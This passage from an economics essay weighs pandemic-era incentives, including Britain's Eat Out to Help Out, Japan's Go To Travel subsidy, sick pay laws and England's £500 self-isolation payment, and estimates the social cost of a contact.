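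Even on Fetzer's lowest figure, the design was poor, because the government tried to protect jobs by paying for an activity that spread the disease. It could have extended the discount to takeaway meals, or paid restaurants and their staff directly, as it was already doing through its furlough scheme, which covered most of the wages of staff who had no work. In his *Non-Technical Summary*, Fetzer suggests that longer furlough and higher sick pay would have been better value. The models in which a planner encourages people to go out don't justify the scheme either, since they assume that no vaccine is coming, whereas Britain vaccinated its first patients a little over three months after the last subsidised meal.

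### Half-price holidays in Japan

Japan's Go To Travel campaign started on 22 July 2020 and was much more generous to each customer. According to *Balancing Public & Economic Health in Japan during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the state covered half the cost of a domestic trip, up to 20,000 yen per person, or 10,000 yen for a day trip. Travellers received 35 percent of the cost as a discount and 15 percent as vouchers to spend at their destination. The government excluded Tokyo, where cases were highest, until October, and suspended the whole campaign on 28 December as infections rose.

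The most quoted result, from the before-and-after comparison in *"Go To Travel" Campaign and Travel-Associated Coronavirus Disease 2019 Cases*, is that tourism-related cases were almost eight times as frequent in the campaign's first weeks as in the month before. But cases of every kind were rising in Japan from late June, before anyone had used the discount, and the summer holidays begin in late July. If infections triple and the number of travellers doubles, travel-related cases will rise about sixfold without any subsidy. Travel-related cases also kept rising in August after the national wave had started to recede, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an effect.

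Later work has not isolated the campaign's effect. *Associations between components of household expenditures and the rate of change* found that spending on domestic travel packages, along with other kinds of spending, made a "non-negligible" contribution to the growth of cases during the campaign. The study acknowledges that some of those trips would have taken place at full price. It also cites an internet survey in which people who had used the campaign were more likely to report symptoms of COVID-19, but people willing to travel in a pandemic may take other risks. Nobody has found a comparison in Japan as useful as Fetzer's between neighbourhoods with different levels of take-up.

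Unlike most restaurant meals, trips can bring infection to places that had none. *Personal infection prevention behaviors and campaign to encourage travel during COVID-19* mentions research suggesting that the travel campaign carried infections from cities to rural areas. The first case in a remote town could start an outbreak that would otherwise have come months later or not at all, whereas Tokyo already had thousands of cases in August 2020.

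### Sick pay and the person with nothing left to fear

An infected worker has no selfish reason to avoid a crowded workplace. If she earns £90 a day and has no sick pay, she loses £90 for each day she stays at home and gains only rest. Sick pay removes that loss. It also covers people who never take a test, because symptoms are usually enough to qualify.

Workers who deal with the public often lack paid sick leave. *Associations Between a New York City Paid Sick Leave Mandate* reports that 29 percent of American workers, and 68 percent of those on low wages, were not eligible for it in 2019.

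In March 2020, Congress passed an emergency law that filled part of this gap until the end of the year. According to *Has the COVID-19 Pandemic Accelerated the Future of Work*, employers with fewer than 500 workers had to give 80 hours of paid leave to staff who were in quarantine or had symptoms. Around a dozen states already had sick pay laws, so the new right changed less there. In *Health Affairs*, Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth (2020) compared these states with those where workers gained the right, before and after the law took effect. They found about 400 fewer confirmed cases per day in each state where workers gained the right, or one case prevented per day for every 1,300 workers who gained it.

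It is plausible that the law reduced cases, but the size of the estimate is surprising. A reduction of 400 cases a day in each of nearly 40 states adds up to about 15,000, at a time when the whole country was confirming 25,000 to 30,000. An effect that large would be remarkable because the law exempted large companies, which employ about half of the private workforce. The comparison states included New Jersey and Massachusetts, which had two of the worst epidemics that April. If cases there were rising faster for other reasons, the comparison would overstate the effect of sick pay. Pichler and colleagues adjusted for testing and stay-at-home orders, but these adjustments can't fully correct for epidemics at different stages.

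The evidence on influenza covers more years and is easier to believe. In a 2021 study of data from 2010 to 2018, the same three economists found that state sick pay laws reduced doctor-certified influenza-like illness by about 11 percent in their first year. States adopted these laws at different times, so a single bad season is unlikely to explain the result.

Other studies support the assumption that people with sick pay go to work less when they are ill. In *Paid Leave and Access to Telework as Work Attendance Determinants*, Ahmed, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied American workers who saw a doctor for a respiratory illness in the 2017–18 season. Those with paid leave went to their workplace on fewer of the first three days of illness. But workers with paid leave also tend to have better jobs in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

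The restaurant chain Olive Garden was too big for the emergency law to apply, but it introduced paid sick leave in 2020 under intense public pressure, which created something closer to an experiment. Schneider, Harknett and Vivas-Portillo (2021), in *Olive Garden's Expansion Of Paid Sick Leave During COVID-19*, compared its staff with workers at other restaurants, using surveys of 10,306 people between 2017 and the autumn of 2020. The share of employees who worked while sick fell at Olive Garden relative to the other restaurants. The result comes from one company and relies on workers' own reports, but it shows that low-paid staff who serve food to the public responded to paid sick leave.

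A sick worker can do most damage in a care home. Shallcross and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 5,000 homes in England after the first wave. Where staff received sick pay, the odds of infection were about 20 percent lower for residents and 30 percent lower for staff, though these homes may also have been better run. The Covid-19 Inquiry's report on the care sector, published in October 2026, nevertheless accepts that workers who have to isolate should not lose money by it, according to the trade union UVW's *Covid-19 Inquiry recognises financial support for care workers would have saved lives* (2026). UVW represents many migrant workers and points out that pay was only part of their problem. Some feared that staying at home would endanger their right to work in Britain, which sick pay does not address.

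### Five hundred pounds to isolate

British statutory sick pay was £95.85 a week in 2020, and the lowest earners and the self-employed got nothing. In September, the government tried out an extra £13 a day for people isolating in three areas of north-west England. At the end of the month, it made isolation a legal duty across England, with fines starting at £1,000, and introduced a £500 payment for people on low incomes.

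To receive the £500, a person had to be told to isolate by the national tracing service, be unable to work from home, lose income and, in most cases, receive a means-tested benefit. Councils could make discretionary payments to others in hardship. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies low pay, calculated that about one worker in eight was entitled to the main payment. Parents who had to stay at home with an isolating child could not claim until March 2021. Figures that councils released in early 2021 suggest they rejected about two-thirds of applications, so a worker deciding whether to stay at home could not count on the money.

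Nobody ran a trial of the £500 payment, and surveys do not show what effect it had. Smith and colleagues (2021) analysed 37 surveys carried out in the United Kingdom between March 2020 and January 2021. Of people who had had symptoms, 43 percent said they had isolated for the full period, and only 18 percent had requested a test. Both figures were somewhat higher in January 2021, after the payment began, but by then the country was in lockdown and infections were near their peak. People in financial hardship were less likely to comply. By contrast, when the Office for National Statistics asked people who had tested positive in February 2021, 86 percent reported following the rules.

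The two results are consistent if people who cannot afford to isolate avoid getting tested. Suppose that a worker with a cough has a 10 percent chance of testing positive and would then lose £600 in wages. The test has an expected cost of £60, and she has little reason to want the result if her illness is mild. A guaranteed payment of £500 would reduce the expected cost to £10, but if she thinks she has only a one in three chance of getting the money, it is still about £43. A narrow scheme can therefore fail because it leaves people unwilling to get tested.

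The Australian state of Victoria found that about nine in ten people who tested positive in two weeks of July 2020 had not isolated between falling ill and getting tested. The state then offered 450 Australian dollars to workers without sick leave who stayed at home while they waited for a result, and those who tested positive could get 1,500 dollars.

It is uncertain how much payments increase compliance. In an Israeli survey that Bodas and Peleg published in 2020, 94 percent of adults said they would obey a quarantine order if the state replaced their wages, and 57 percent said they would if it did not. These were only intentions, stated at the start of the pandemic, but the gap is far larger than the few percentage points by which payments raised vaccination rates. This is probably because most people in quarantine want to comply but cannot afford to, while many of the unvaccinated did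 not want the vaccine.

Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that the government had feared the opposite problem, that people would "game" more generous payments. Someone with no good reason to claim could ask an infected friend to name her as a contact. Payments also make infection less costly, which weakens the reason to avoid it. This second effect should be small for most people, because £500 was worth about $650, less than 4 percent of the $18,000 that an infection cost the average patient in the American estimates from mid-2020. It could matter more for a healthy 20-year-old on a low wage. Experience with ordinary sick pay is fairly reassuring. Maclean, Pichler and Ziebarth found that American workers who gained it under state laws took only about two more sick days a year.

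Some false claims are acceptable because each genuine isolation brings such a large benefit. Korinek estimated in late 2020 that each week an infectious person does not isolate costs other people at least $46,000. On that figure, the £500 would pay for itself if it led one infectious recipient in 70 to stay at home for a week. The case is weaker for contacts, because most of them are not infected. If one in ten is, the payment would have to lead one contact in seven to stay at home to break even. The government could also have afforded the payments. England confirmed about 45,000 infections during the five weeks of Eat Out to Help Out, and £500 for each would have cost £23 million, under 3 percent of what the government spent on meals.

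Richard Machin, a social policy researcher, wrote an expert report on financial support and compliance, and gave evidence on it to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026) summarises his view that hardship was a significant barrier to compliance. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its report on testing, tracing and isolation on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report identifies too little financial and practical help as one reason people did not isolate, and recommends reliable support in any future system. Since April 2026, ordinary sick pay in Britain has started on the first day of illness, and the lowest earners now qualify.

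### What a contact costs other people

To judge whether any of these sums was the right size, a government needs to know how much harm a contact does. In *The social cost of contacts*, Quaas, Meya and colleagues (2021) studied this for the first wave in Germany, using an SIR model in which people enjoy company. They used a German survey from the start of the pandemic to estimate how far people were keeping their distance and how much they did so for the sake of others. From this they calculated the gap between the private and the social cost of a contact. Under their optimal policy, people cut contacts drastically at first, until the disease has almost disappeared, and then keep them low enough that it stays rare.

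A rough calculation shows how much this cost varies. The American estimates from mid-2020 put the total cost of an infection at $55,000, or about £42,000, of which others bear £28,000. Suppose that a close contact between an infectious and a susceptible person transmits the virus 5 percent of the time. This is the harm to others from one such contact:

| Who has the contact | Cost to others |
|---|---|
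| Someone who knows she is infectious | £2,100 |
| A random person, 1 in 2,000 infectious (England, August 2020) | £1.75 |
| A random person, 1 in 50 infectious (England, early January 2021) | £70 |

The figures for a random person include both the chance that she infects somebody and the chance that she catches the virus and passes it on later.

Fetzer's estimates give a similar answer for restaurants. England's share of the subsidised meals was probably about 135 million. If a third of these were extra meals, and those extra meals caused 7,800 to 21,800 infections that each cost others £28,000, the harm to others was between £5 and £14 per extra meal. A tax of that size would have corrected for this harm, but the government instead paid a subsidy of £5.30 per meal. The same discount in January would have been many times more harmful.

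These amounts all depend on an American value of life several times higher than the one British officials use. The amounts would fall by more than half with the New Zealand estimates of what an infection costs. Their ranking would not change, because it depends on the probabilities. In August 2020, one contact by a person who knew she was infectious did as much harm as 1,200 contacts by people chosen at random.
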